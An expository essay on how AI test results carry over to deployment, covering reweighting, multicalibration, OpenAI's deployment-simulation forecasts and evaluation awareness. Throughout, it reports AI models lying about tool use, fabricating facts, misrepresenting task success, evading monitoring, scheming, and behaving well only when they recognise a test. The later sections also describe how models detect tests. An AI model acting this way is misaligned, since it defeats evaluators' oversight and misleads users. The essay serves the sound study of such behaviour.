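Two sound studies can fail to support a combined conclusion because they measure different things. Suppose a model answers 90% of the supplied-text questions correctly, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in its drafts. Both figures could be right even if one in five final memos omits a decisive case, because neither study looked for omissions. In a similar real case, vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases, but Magesh and colleagues (2025), whom Reynolds cites, found that two of them hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

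A chain can also fail when all five fields match. Suppose lawyers check 1,000 drafts from each of two systems and catch 90% of the defects overall. The system with the lower benchmark score produces 180 defects, mostly invented citations, and the lawyers catch 176. The higher-scoring system produces 20, mostly omissions, and they catch four. That leaves four defects from the lower-scoring system and 16 from the higher-scoring one, so the system with better drafts produces worse final memos. Applying the 90% rate to each system would have predicted 18 and two. The overall rate was correct, but it averaged over a statistically relevant difference between the systems.

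An overall pass rate can stay nearly the same while scores on individual questions change, so detecting these changes requires results for individual cases. Reynolds reports data from an experiment by Zhang and colleagues that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons, overall scores typically moved by less than one percentage point, while scores on individual questions moved by almost seven points on average. The comparisons shared questions and related models, so they are not 32 independent findings.

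### Correct on average in many subsets

Computer scientists have developed a way to avoid choosing a single subset. They take a model that predicts each request's probability of passing and compare its average prediction with the pass rate in many subsets. If the model gives tool requests an average probability of 99% and only 96% pass, the model is wrong, even though nobody can observe the probability for a single request. A model is multicalibrated for a family of subsets if its average prediction is close to the pass rate in each.

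Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018 and showed how to build such a model. When the model's average prediction is wrong in some subset, the method shifts the predictions there to correct it, then checks the other subsets again. Each correction lowers the model's average squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the process has to stop. According to Chang and colleagues, the data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of subsets, but it also grows as the smallest subset gets rarer. This is another reason to exclude a list of ten failed requests, because almost no future requests would match it.

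Suppose the assistant handles four equally common kinds of tool request, and a very large test has measured their pass rates almost exactly. One model predicts pass rates from the tool, and another from whether the request opens a conversation or follows up on an earlier one.

| Kind of request | Actual pass rate | Tool model | Conversation model | Tool model, corrected | Conversation model, corrected |
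|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database, opening | 98% | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Database, follow-up | 94% | 96% | 88% | 96% | 94% |
| Email, opening | 94% | 88% | 96% | 94% | 96% |
| Email, follow-up | 82% | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |

The tool model's average prediction matches the pass rate for database requests (96%) and email requests (88%). But its average prediction for opening requests is 92%, while 96% of them pass, so it isn't multicalibrated for a family of subsets that includes opening requests.

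The corrected columns come from Reconcile, the algorithm by Roth and colleagues from the previous section. It splits the cases where the models disagree into two groups, according to which model predicts the higher pass rate. If the models disagree often enough, at least one group will have enough cases to measure the actual pass rate, and the models' average predictions for that group can't both be right. For database follow-ups, the tool model predicts 96% and the conversation model 88%. The actual rate is 94%, so Reconcile changes the conversation model's prediction, which is further off, to 94%. For opening email requests, the tool model is further off, so its prediction is changed to 94%. The models now differ by at most two points, and both are more accurate.

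The models also agree on 88% for email follow-ups, which is six points too high. Roth and colleagues say their method guarantees that the models agree, but not that they are correct. It finds an error only if the models disagree about it, so an error they share goes undetected.

The choice of family leaves similar gaps. Suppose a model has to be exactly right on average for database requests, email requests, opening requests and follow-ups. It could still assign email follow-ups any figure from 76% to 84% and offset the error in the other combinations. Adding email follow-ups to the family would fix their figure at 82%, and would also fix the figures for the other three combinations. But the same problem would then arise within email follow-ups, for example with long and short ones.

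*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) also discusses calibration on sets of cases, and argues that the reference class problem is not a problem. The example suggests that this is too optimistic for someone with limited data. She no longer has to pick one class, but she has to pick a family of classes, and her predictions can depend on her choice. Philip Dawid proved in 1985 that two computable forecasters must end up agreeing if both are calibrated on every subset that a computer can select. His result requires infinite data, so the forecasters can still disagree about any finite set of cases.

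The method needs more data when failures are rare. A model that gives every request a 100% chance of passing is within one percentage point of the assistant's actual pass rate, so a tolerance of five points would be useless here. The number of cases that Reconcile needs for its guarantee grows roughly with the fifth power of the required precision, so going from five points to half a point would multiply it by about 100,000. Less data may often be enough in practice. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) tries the procedure on five standard datasets, including ones on credit and crime, but none of them concerns tests of AI systems.

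The models will still disagree on some requests. Roth and colleagues suggest giving such cases more attention, for example by sending them to a panel of experts, which is practical because there are few such cases. A company could similarly pass these requests to a member of staff.

### Testing whether being tested matters

The feature that matters most for predicting behavior in deployment is whether a case is part of an evaluation, and all 1,000 test cases were. Comparing subsets of them therefore can't show whether being evaluated affected the system's results.

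Ebtekar and colleagues give a mathematical example of how much this can matter. Their ideal predictor sees a long run of 0s and has to predict the next digit. If the next digit continues the same sequence, the predictor becomes more certain of another 0 as the run gets longer. If the run is only background information for a new sequence, the probability it assigns to a 1 stays above a fixed minimum, however long the run is. If the 0s stand for passes, an evaluator has to decide whether the first customer request continues the test or starts something new, and she can't determine which from the passes alone.

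To find out, she needs cases from both testing and ordinary use. During a limited trial, she could toss a coin for each real request to decide whether it reaches the assistant through the test set-up or the ordinary service. The same build would answer both groups, and scorers would apply the same rule without knowing which group an answer came from. The coin toss makes the groups alike on average in language, difficulty and use of tools, so a difference too large to be chance would show that the set-up itself affects the pass rate. She would then have to treat tests and use as separate classes.

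To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%, she would need about 2,300 requests in each group. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would take about 23,500 in each. If each group of 2,300 had 23 failures, the true rates could still differ by about 0.6 percentage points in either direction, or 600 failures per 100,000 requests.

The same design works for any suspected condition that she can safely switch on and off, but it cannot measure the effect of conditions that are the same in both groups. For example, if the system reacts to signs of testing (discussed in a later section) and those signs are present throughout the trial, the comparison will miss the effect.

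## When test cases are not drawn from deployment

The coin toss requires real requests, and before launch the evaluator has none. She has only the 1,000 requests that her testers chose, four fifths of them routine. Suppose that customers will send a different mix, in which 40% of requests are routine and 60% need tools. If each kind passes as often in use as it did in the test, the deployment rate will be

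0.4 × 99.75% + 0.6 × 96% = 97.5%

That means about 2,500 failures in 100,000 requests, compared with the 1,000 expected from the overall pass rate of 99%. Both estimates are for the same assistant and differ only in the weights used. Statisticians call this adjustment reweighting.

The new figure is less precise than the original 99%, because the 200 tool requests now carry 60% of the weight. Its standard error is 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for the original. The 1,000 test cases estimate the pass rate on this traffic about as precisely as 350 requests drawn at random from it would.

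### What reweighting assumes

The calculation is correct only if the evaluator knows each subgroup's share of deployment requests, has chosen the right subgroups, and can rely on the system to pass at the same rate within each subgroup in deployment as in the test.

If her estimate of the shares is wrong, every ten percentage points of traffic that moves from routine requests to tool requests adds 375 failures per 100,000 requests. If she knows only that 50% to 70% of requests will need tools, she should expect a pass rate between 97.1% and 97.9%.

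Choosing the wrong subgroups can cause a larger error. In the earlier example, the database was slow for 6% of tool requests. Half of those failed, compared with about 1.1% of the other tool requests. If the database is slow for 20% of tool requests in deployment, about 10.9% of all tool requests will fail, and the overall pass rate will be 93.4%. An evaluator who split the requests only by whether they needed tools would still predict 97.5%.

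The third condition fails when customers' tool requests are harder than the testers', arrive late in a long conversation, or differ in any of the ways that Reynolds's projectibility audit is meant to reveal. Reweighting the test cases can't correct for this, because none of them has the missing feature.

Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, measured a gap of this kind outside language models. They trained neural networks to locate a person in a mine from a smartphone's magnetic readings. The usual test, which sets aside a random part of the recordings, overstated performance by 0.14 compared with tests on a phone absent from training, and by 0.41 compared with tests on a new person. This was partly because overlapping stretches of the same walk ended up in both the training and the test data.

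### Traffic that nobody tested

Suppose that 10% of the traffic is of a kind the testers never tried, such as requests with a photograph attached, and that the other 90% has the 40/60 mix. The tested kinds contribute 0.9 × 97.5%, or 87.75 percentage points, to the overall pass rate. The untested kind could contribute anywhere from 0 to 10 points. Based on the test data alone, the deployment pass rate could be anywhere from 87.75% to 97.75%, which means between 2,250 and 12,250 failures in 100,000 requests.

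Testing more routine and tool requests won't narrow this range. An evaluator who wants a single figure has to assume a pass rate for requests with photographs, and people often do so without noticing. Leaving these requests out of the calculation gives 97.5%, which is correct only if they pass exactly as often as the others do on average.

Testing even a few requests of the missing kind narrows the range far more than adding many tests of the kinds already covered. If 50 requests with photographs all pass, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate for such requests is 5.8%. The bottom of the range then rises from 87.75% to about 97.2%, ignoring sampling error in the other 90% of requests.

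### Replaying real conversations

Test cases drawn from real use already include each kind of case in the right proportion, even kinds that nobody has thought to define. A new model has no real use yet, so *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) uses the previous model's conversations to forecast how often a new OpenAI model will misbehave after release.

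The team picks a user message at random from the older model's recent traffic and keeps the conversation up to and including that message, which they call the prefix. The new model then writes the next reply. A grader, a language model instructed to spot one kind of misbehaviour, labels the reply. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast for that kind of misbehaviour. After release, the team runs the same graders on the new model's real replies and compares the two rates.

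The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, recorded between August 2025 and March 2026. It covered only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts, API use, the coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file, so the results provide little evidence about how the models behave in those settings.

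The graders looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine concerned dishonest or evasive conduct, such as inventing tool results or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the measured rates. Those rates therefore couldn't have influenced the GPT-5.4 forecasts, but the forecasts in the main analysis were completed only after the model's release.

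### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and measured rates across 60 combinations of category and release. The median error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast off by that factor is either 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

These figures are less impressive than they look. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so repeating the previous model's rates would have predicted about as well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates. Both have a median error of about 1.5.

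Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this "same as last model" forecast, but the results didn't support it. They used a proper scoring rule that penalises a forecast more heavily the lower the probability it gave to the observed count. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (*p* = 0.66). The table shows some of the underlying rates, in cases per 100,000 replies.

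| Category | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Stating that it is in an evaluation | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools about three times as often as its predecessor, an increase that the simple forecast of no change missed. But relative to the simple forecast, it lost about as much accuracy on fabricated facts as it had gained on tools, because it forecast a large fall and the rate rose. The simulation was closer than the simple forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine, where rates changed less and a forecast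 of no change was bound to do well.

The worst error concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The forecast was for a large fall, but the measured rate tripled, reaching 21 times the forecast. The forecast pass rate was 99.998% and the measured pass rate was 99.965%, so a reader who saw only pass rates might not have noticed the error.

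### Comparison with tests built from difficult prompts

OpenAI already had another way to anticipate changes, a set of tests called Challenging Prompts. These tests consist of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, and they cover nine of the content categories. If a new model does worse on them than its predecessor, we might expect it to do worse in deployment too.

Over three releases, the rates in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did in seven (54%). Over all 27 comparisons, including the smaller changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the prompts 16 times.

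Three of the prompts' six errors on the larger changes concerned extremism. None of the models produced any extremist content in that test, so it couldn't show an increase or a decrease. Without those three cases, the simulation is right on nine out of ten and the prompts on seven out of ten, so the simulation is still more accurate, but by a smaller margin.

The 92% covers only rates that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Nobody knows before a release which rates those will be, so the figure isn't the probability that a new forecast will get the direction right. The Decoder reported it without mentioning the restriction.

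The team also forecast actual rates from the difficult-prompt results, using a fit of how those results had related to measured rates for earlier models. The simulation beat these forecasts in six of nine categories (*p* = 0.047). Before the team corrected a mistake in calculating the forecasts, the count was eight of nine and *p* was 0.006. Williams and colleagues made the correction after seeing the outcomes, so they say that nobody should treat this result as confirmatory.

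Difficult prompts are used to test how a model handles cases that are rare in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the error rates on its set don't represent average traffic. Reweighting can't convert them into a deployment rate, because the conversations were chosen based on how earlier models had responded, and nobody knows what share of future traffic will resemble them.

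### Where the errors came from

A forecast of this kind can be wrong because users have different conversations with the new model, or because the replay doesn't reproduce deployment conditions. Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of error by running GPT-5.4 on prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic and on prefixes from its own.

The replay of GPT-5.4 on its own traffic used the right conversations by construction, so any remaining gap from its measured rates came from the replay conditions. The two replays had the same conditions, so any gap between them came from the conversations. Most of the largest errors came from the replay conditions. With perfect conditions, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

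In reweighting terms, the simulation had roughly the right shares but the wrong pass rates. The team thinks the pass rates were wrong mainly because it generated the replies with different software from the live service. It has since fixed this. If that was the main cause, future errors should be smaller, but only another release can confirm it.

The conversations mattered less here partly because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products whose users wanted similar things. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same would hold for a model with substantially new abilities, which people might use in new ways. Each replay also covers only one reply, so it can't show how users and the new model would adapt to each other. The team found no clear benefit from simulating several turns, but calls those experiments preliminary.

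Misbehaviour rates varied from week to week, even for a single model. For the typical category, they varied more while one model was in service than from one model to the next, though OpenAI was also changing its instructions to the models during that time. A "deployment rate" is therefore an average over some period, and a forecast should state which period. Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent conversations as prefixes.

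### Agents and their tools

Replay is hardest when a model takes actions as well as producing text. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading files and sending requests over a network, and by the time of replay the files have changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would be dangerous, because it might cause the harm being forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex. They gave the second model the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services. Another model then compared real and simulated runs and tried to pick out the real one. It mistakenly chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator had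 none of this help and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

That is strong evidence of realism, although a judge can mistake a run for a real one even when it differs in a way that changes what the agent does. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks was a more direct check. OpenAI reports that the misbehaviour rates in the replay matched the real rates just about within the margin of error.

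OpenAI has since applied simulation to GPT-6 Astra, using more than 54,000 of these internal tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff writing code inside an AI company are a narrow population, so the comparison is better evidence of how Astra behaves when they use it than of how it behaves when customers do.

### Whether models recognise the replay as a test

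Replayed conversations should also look less like tests than conventional evaluations do. To check this, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2, in a separate session, classify each conversation as real use or an evaluation. They also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test and for "metagaming", their term for any reasoning about grading or oversight.

| Measure | Real use | Replayed conversations | Conventional evaluations |
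|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 labels it an evaluation | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

Most of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for evaluations involved users testing its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. It often recognised the conventional evaluations by their format, such as exam-style questions.

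Two of the three measures were noticeably lower in replay than in real use. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* attributes this to tool errors and other surprises, which tend to make a model remark that it may be in a test. If that is right, replay also differed from real use in having fewer of these surprises.

### Failures too rare to replay

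OpenAI says the method is limited to behaviours that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages. A simulation of one million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

Williams and colleagues suggest that developers could replay more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then correct for the oversampling. Suppose that all the failures of some kind occur in the 1% of conversations that concern medicines, at a rate of one in 100,000. Replaying a million of those conversations would produce about ten failures. Multiplying the failure rate in that sample by 1% would give the overall rate, one in 10 million. This is reweighting again, but with a mix that the developer has skewed on purpose. It works only if the developer knows where the failures are, and replaying old prefixes can't reveal a failure that depends on a tool the old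 model didn't have.

The team also looked for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed in advance. It registered the hypothesis that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind in more than about 0.003% of replies, and its audit of real conversations found none. The conclusion depends on the audit catching every kind that appears ten or more times in the sample. The only evidence of the automated audit's sensitivity is that it found calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, in a simulation of that model. That audit was retrospective, and the behaviour was relatively common.

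### Checks from outside the company

OpenAI developed this method, ran it on its own models with its own graders, and judged the results against data that only it holds. Lin and colleagues describe the same tension in studies of self-driving cars. Waymo could compare its crash rate with that of human drivers because it knew how far its cars had driven, but it also had an interest in the answer. Lin and colleagues don't think this invalidates such studies, but they ask for openness about definitions and methods, and for independent replication where possible.

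Williams and colleagues were fairly open. They published the rates for every category and reported two corrections that made their method look worse. But no outside group seems to have replicated the study, and none could fully do so without access to private conversations.

WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that people held with older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share, can partly substitute for recent private data. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. In 64% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts were right about which would misbehave more often, where guessing would give 50%.

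*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines forecasts made from WildChat, a public dataset. Across five OpenAI models, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with measured rates. About 95% were within a factor of 11, which is accurate enough to separate common problems from rare ones but not to tell whether a problem has doubled. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely connected with agents and tools as for the others. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, and in 3% of them the user only says hello.

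They also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic built to provoke serious misbehaviour in invented scenarios, and the two rankings of those models were almost identical. This could mean that ordinary chats reveal how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll think it could equally mean that Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults, such as making things up. They acknowledge that their judge may favour models from its own company. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

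### Tests that ask a model what it would do

In many published safety tests, the model reads a few lines describing a situation and says what it would do, or which of several actions is right, without taking any action itself. In TrustLLM, for example, the model reads that it is a babysitter and has to judge two actions, exposing the child to something lethal and keeping the child safe.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that questionnaire answers are a poor guide to how AI agents behave. An agent is a language model inside a scaffold that lets it act. Inferring an agent's safety from a questionnaire, they say, requires assuming that the model's answers predict its behaviour inside a scaffold, and that its behaviour in one real situation predicts its behaviour in another. They concentrate on the first assumption,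 which they think others have neglected.

Their argument starts from four differences between answering and acting:

- **Inputs.** The questionnaire states the morally important facts, whereas an agent has to find them among emails, files and chat messages.
- **Outputs.** The questionnaire offers a few options, whereas an agent builds up a course of action from small steps that may each look harmless.
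- **Interaction.** An answer is the end of a questionnaire item, whereas an agent sees the results of its action and continues.
- **Processing.** A scaffold prompts the model to plan and lets it retrieve earlier information, which changes how it reaches a decision.

One example is a question that tells a model it will be replaced tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. A real agent in that position would see office chatter about lunch, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email about a new model. It would have to work out that the email meant its own replacement, and nobody would suggest that it could copy itself.

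Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models that refuse a harmful request in a chat often carry it out as agents, even when no one tries to trick them. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a misaligned model with human feedback, a standard safety method, and found that it behaved well in chat tests but not in tasks that required it to act. Other studies show that small changes in wording can change a model's answers, even when the meaning stays the same. If a model is asked what it would do in a situation and its answer changes with the wording, at least one of its answers is wrong.

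The experiments on refusals seem to be the strongest part of the case, because they compare the same model in both roles. Some of the other evidence is less relevant. In one study, a model with tools correctly answered 27.3% of a set of questions about dates, while a similar model without tools answered 3.9%. This shows that tools change what a model can do, but not that a model's answers about right and wrong are uninformative.

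A safety questionnaire could be useful for ranking models even if its answers don't match an agent's conduct case by case, as long as models with better answers also tend to behave better as agents. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that a personality questionnaire is valid in this sense if people who score as extraverts tend to behave like extraverts. They agree that whether the same holds for safety questionnaires is an open empirical question, and they call their own evidence preliminary. But a correlation across models wouldn't be enough to infer how often a particular agent will fail. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also exempt from their criticism tests that aren't meant to measure conduct, such as tests of whether a model can predict people's moral judgements.

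Relying on a questionnaire to evaluate the assistant would be like testing it only on routine requests when 60% of its traffic needs tools. Without an assumption connecting its performance on the two kinds of request, the results would be consistent with any deployment pass rate from 39.9% to 99.9%.

### Scoring predictions

Every method in this section assumes something about how test results carry over to deployment. We can check an evaluator's assumptions by having her make predictions and then scoring them.

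*Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, written by Alan Chan in 2024 for the research organisation GovAI, proposes prediction evaluations, in which a developer sees the results of one set of tests and has to predict the results of another without running it. For example, a regulator could write new tests with more varied inputs, describe them to the developer in detail, and ask whether the model will succeed on each one. If the developer does little better than chance, it doesn't understand how its results generalise, and the regulator might then require more testing or delay the release.

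The second set of tests stands in for real use, but it may leave out the same things as the first set. Chan notes that understanding how results generalise requires knowing both what conditions a model will meet and how it will behave in them, and that his proposal concerns only how it will behave. A developer could therefore predict every test result correctly and still be wrong about the conditions the model will meet in use. Williams and colleagues tested both kinds of knowledge by scoring their forecasts against real conversations, but this can be done only after people have started using the model.

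Chan raises other doubts about his proposal. A developer unsure how far its results generalise could run more tests and skip the predictions. And if everyone is equally bad at predicting, a regulator won't learn much from scoring individual developers.

Penalties can also distort the predictions. Underestimating a danger is usually worse than overestimating it, so a regulator may want to punish underestimates more heavily. A developer would then have a reason to exaggerate every danger. Chan suggests that regulators could also judge the reasoning behind a prediction, or penalise developers who overestimate consistently.

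A score means little without something to compare it with. Chan suggests a control group of people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size. In OpenAI's study, the "same as last model" forecast served as the comparison. The simulation did not beat it overall, which a reader could not tell from the correlation of 0.91 alone.

A record of scored predictions over several releases also shows how much error to expect in the next prediction. Suppose the company behind the assistant had forecast the failure rates of 20 earlier releases, and half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the truth. If it forecast 2,500 failures for the new release, there would be about an even chance that the true number is between 1,700 and 3,750. This assumes the new release is exchangeable with the earlier ones, which would be hard to defend if it were the first that could delete files.

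## Systems that behave differently when tested

Reweighting can correct for a wrong mix of cases, but it doesn't work if the assistant behaves differently when tested. A customer may then send the same request as a tester, with the same tools and settings, and get a different kind of answer. Because being tested changes the probability of each kind of answer, the evaluator would need results from real use to reweight, and there are none before launch.

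Evaluation awareness is a system's recognition, or apparent recognition, that it is being tested. *A Framework for Eval Awareness*, a forum post, distinguishes its effects from those of an ordinary mismatch between test and deployment. In the post's example, a model designs a company's security systems in a test and treats the job as real, but it may still act differently in deployment because the job there is different. An evaluator can fix that mismatch by testing the job the system will do in deployment, but this won't help if the system reacts to the test itself.

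*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) defines the quantity in its title as the difference between a system's average score under test-like conditions and its average score on the same tasks under conditions of ordinary use. The paper proves that an evaluator can't determine this difference from an overall score. Suppose half the cases look like tests and half look like ordinary use. One system passes all the test-like cases and none of the others, while another passes half of each. Both score 50%, however many cases the evaluator averages. An evaluator who knew which cases were which could compare the two halves. Most tests before launch contain only test-like cases, so that comparison isn't possible and the first system would score 100%.

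The direction of the difference matters too. In another of their examples, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the developer's limit is 10%. If separate evidence shows that being tested lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%, which is over the limit. The developer can make this correction only after estimating how much testing changes the rate.

### Three hypotheses about a clean test

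Suppose an evaluator cares only about serious failures, and none of the assistant's ten failures was serious. Before the test, she considered three hypotheses:

- The assistant is sound and never fails seriously (60%).
- It is openly faulty and fails seriously on 1% of requests, both in tests and in use (35%).
- It is faulty only in use, where it fails seriously on 1% of requests, and it passes every test (5%).

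The table shows how her probabilities change as the clean results come in.

| Clean test cases | Sound | Openly faulty | Faulty only in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| 100 | 77.1% | 16.5% | 6.4% |
| 300 | 89.9% | 2.6% | 7.5% |
| 1,000 | 92.3% | 0.002% | 7.7% |
| 10,000 | 92.3% | Practically 0 | 7.7% |

An openly faulty assistant would pass 1,000 tests in a row only about once in 23,000 attempts. A sound assistant and one that behaves well only when tested were both certain to pass them all, so the likelihood ratio between those two is 1 and the odds stay at 12 to 1 in favour of the sound assistant. Both become more probable, but only because an openly faulty assistant has become less probable.

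The test was still worth running because it reduced the probability that the assistant is faulty from 40% to 7.7%, and the expected number of serious failures in 100,000 requests from 400 to 77. But that 77 is an average of two very different outcomes, with a 12 in 13 chance of no serious failures and a 1 in 13 chance of about 1,000.

Further tests of this kind cannot lower the 7.7%, which depends entirely on the evaluator's prior. If she had started with 64% for a sound assistant and 1% for one that is faulty only in use, she would have ended at 1.5%. She has to justify her prior with other knowledge, such as how the company trained the assistant or how similar systems have behaved. The third hypothesis describes a "saferous" system whose condition is that someone is testing it. As we saw, this condition is too simple to dismiss as contrived.

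### What could separate the remaining two

Observing real use is the most direct way to tell a sound assistant from one that is faulty only in use. If reviewers check 300 real requests and find no serious failure, the probability that the assistant is faulty only in use falls from 7.7% to 0.4%. If the reviewers catch only half of all serious failures, it falls to 1.8%. Finding a single serious failure would make it almost certain that the assistant is faulty only in use.

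When a system is observed in deployment, customers bear the risk while the observer learns how it behaves. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that monitors can miss misbehaviour, that rare failures may take a long time to appear, and that safeguards which block an action also hide what the model would have done without them. Observation can still reveal serious problems. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresenting success in around 2% of them and of evading monitoring in another 2% or so.

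Researchers can also try to suppress a model's internal representation of being tested and see whether it starts to fail. Suppose this procedure brings out serious failures in half of the assistants that are faulty only in use, but also disrupts 5% of sound assistants so that they fail. If the assistant passes, the 7.7% probability that it is faulty falls to 4.2%. If it fails, the probability rises to about 45%, so a sound assistant is still slightly more likely. As with red teaming, the evaluator has to know how often the procedure produces failures in both kinds of system.

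Ordinary tests become informative again if the assistant sometimes mistakes them for real use, and the more often it does so, the more informative they are. Suppose it fails to recognise one test in ten and behaves in those cases as it would with customers. It would then fail 0.1% of tests, and 1,000 clean passes would reduce the probability of the third hypothesis from 5% to 3.0%. If it failed to recognise half of all tests, the same result would reduce the probability to less than 0.1%. If it failed to recognise only one in 100, the probability would still rise, to 7.0%.

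### How often models recognise tests

In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked nine leading models which of 1,000 transcripts came from tests. The transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, were split equally between tests and real use, and between chats and agent tasks. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect accuracy scores 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. Human reviewers scored 0.81 on chats, better than any model, and 0.996 on agent tasks.

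These scores show how well models can tell whether they are being tested when someone asks them, but a model in deployment may never consider the question. In some cases, the question itself alerted a model to the test, and all the models guessed "test" too often.

Other studies examine models' internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models distinguish tests from real use better, following a power law. For *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on each of six models. Given one prompt from a test and one from real use, the best probe for each model ranked them correctly more than 70% of the time. This shows that the models contain information that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, but not that they use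 it, and the probes might partly be picking up differences in writing style.

Comparisons between tests and real use are more informative, because a model that suspects a test everywhere isn't distinguishing the two. Vishwarupe and colleagues report such a comparison by Anthropic, which used an interpretability tool to look inside its models for signs that they recognized a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied six models at OpenAI in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the study's figures for how often the models mentioned being tested in their written reasoning.

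| Sign of recognition | In tests | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| Internal signs, SWE-bench Verified (coding problems) | 26% | Under 1% |
| Internal signs, test of destructive coding | 16% | Under 1% |
| Written reasoning, six OpenAI models | 57.0% to 83.7% | 4.6% to 23.5% |

Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that models recognise tests far more often than they say so, since Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in only about 9% of transcripts in one alignment evaluation. The 26% and 16% figures don't come from that evaluation, so the comparison is rough. But the forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness* gives other evidence, reporting that Anthropic's Mythos has behaved as though it recognised a test without mentioning this anywhere in its written reasoning.

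Recent models show more signs of recognizing tests than their predecessors did. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 describes how an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. The forum user cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts reached this level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to the OpenAI system card quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

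### How recognition changes behaviour

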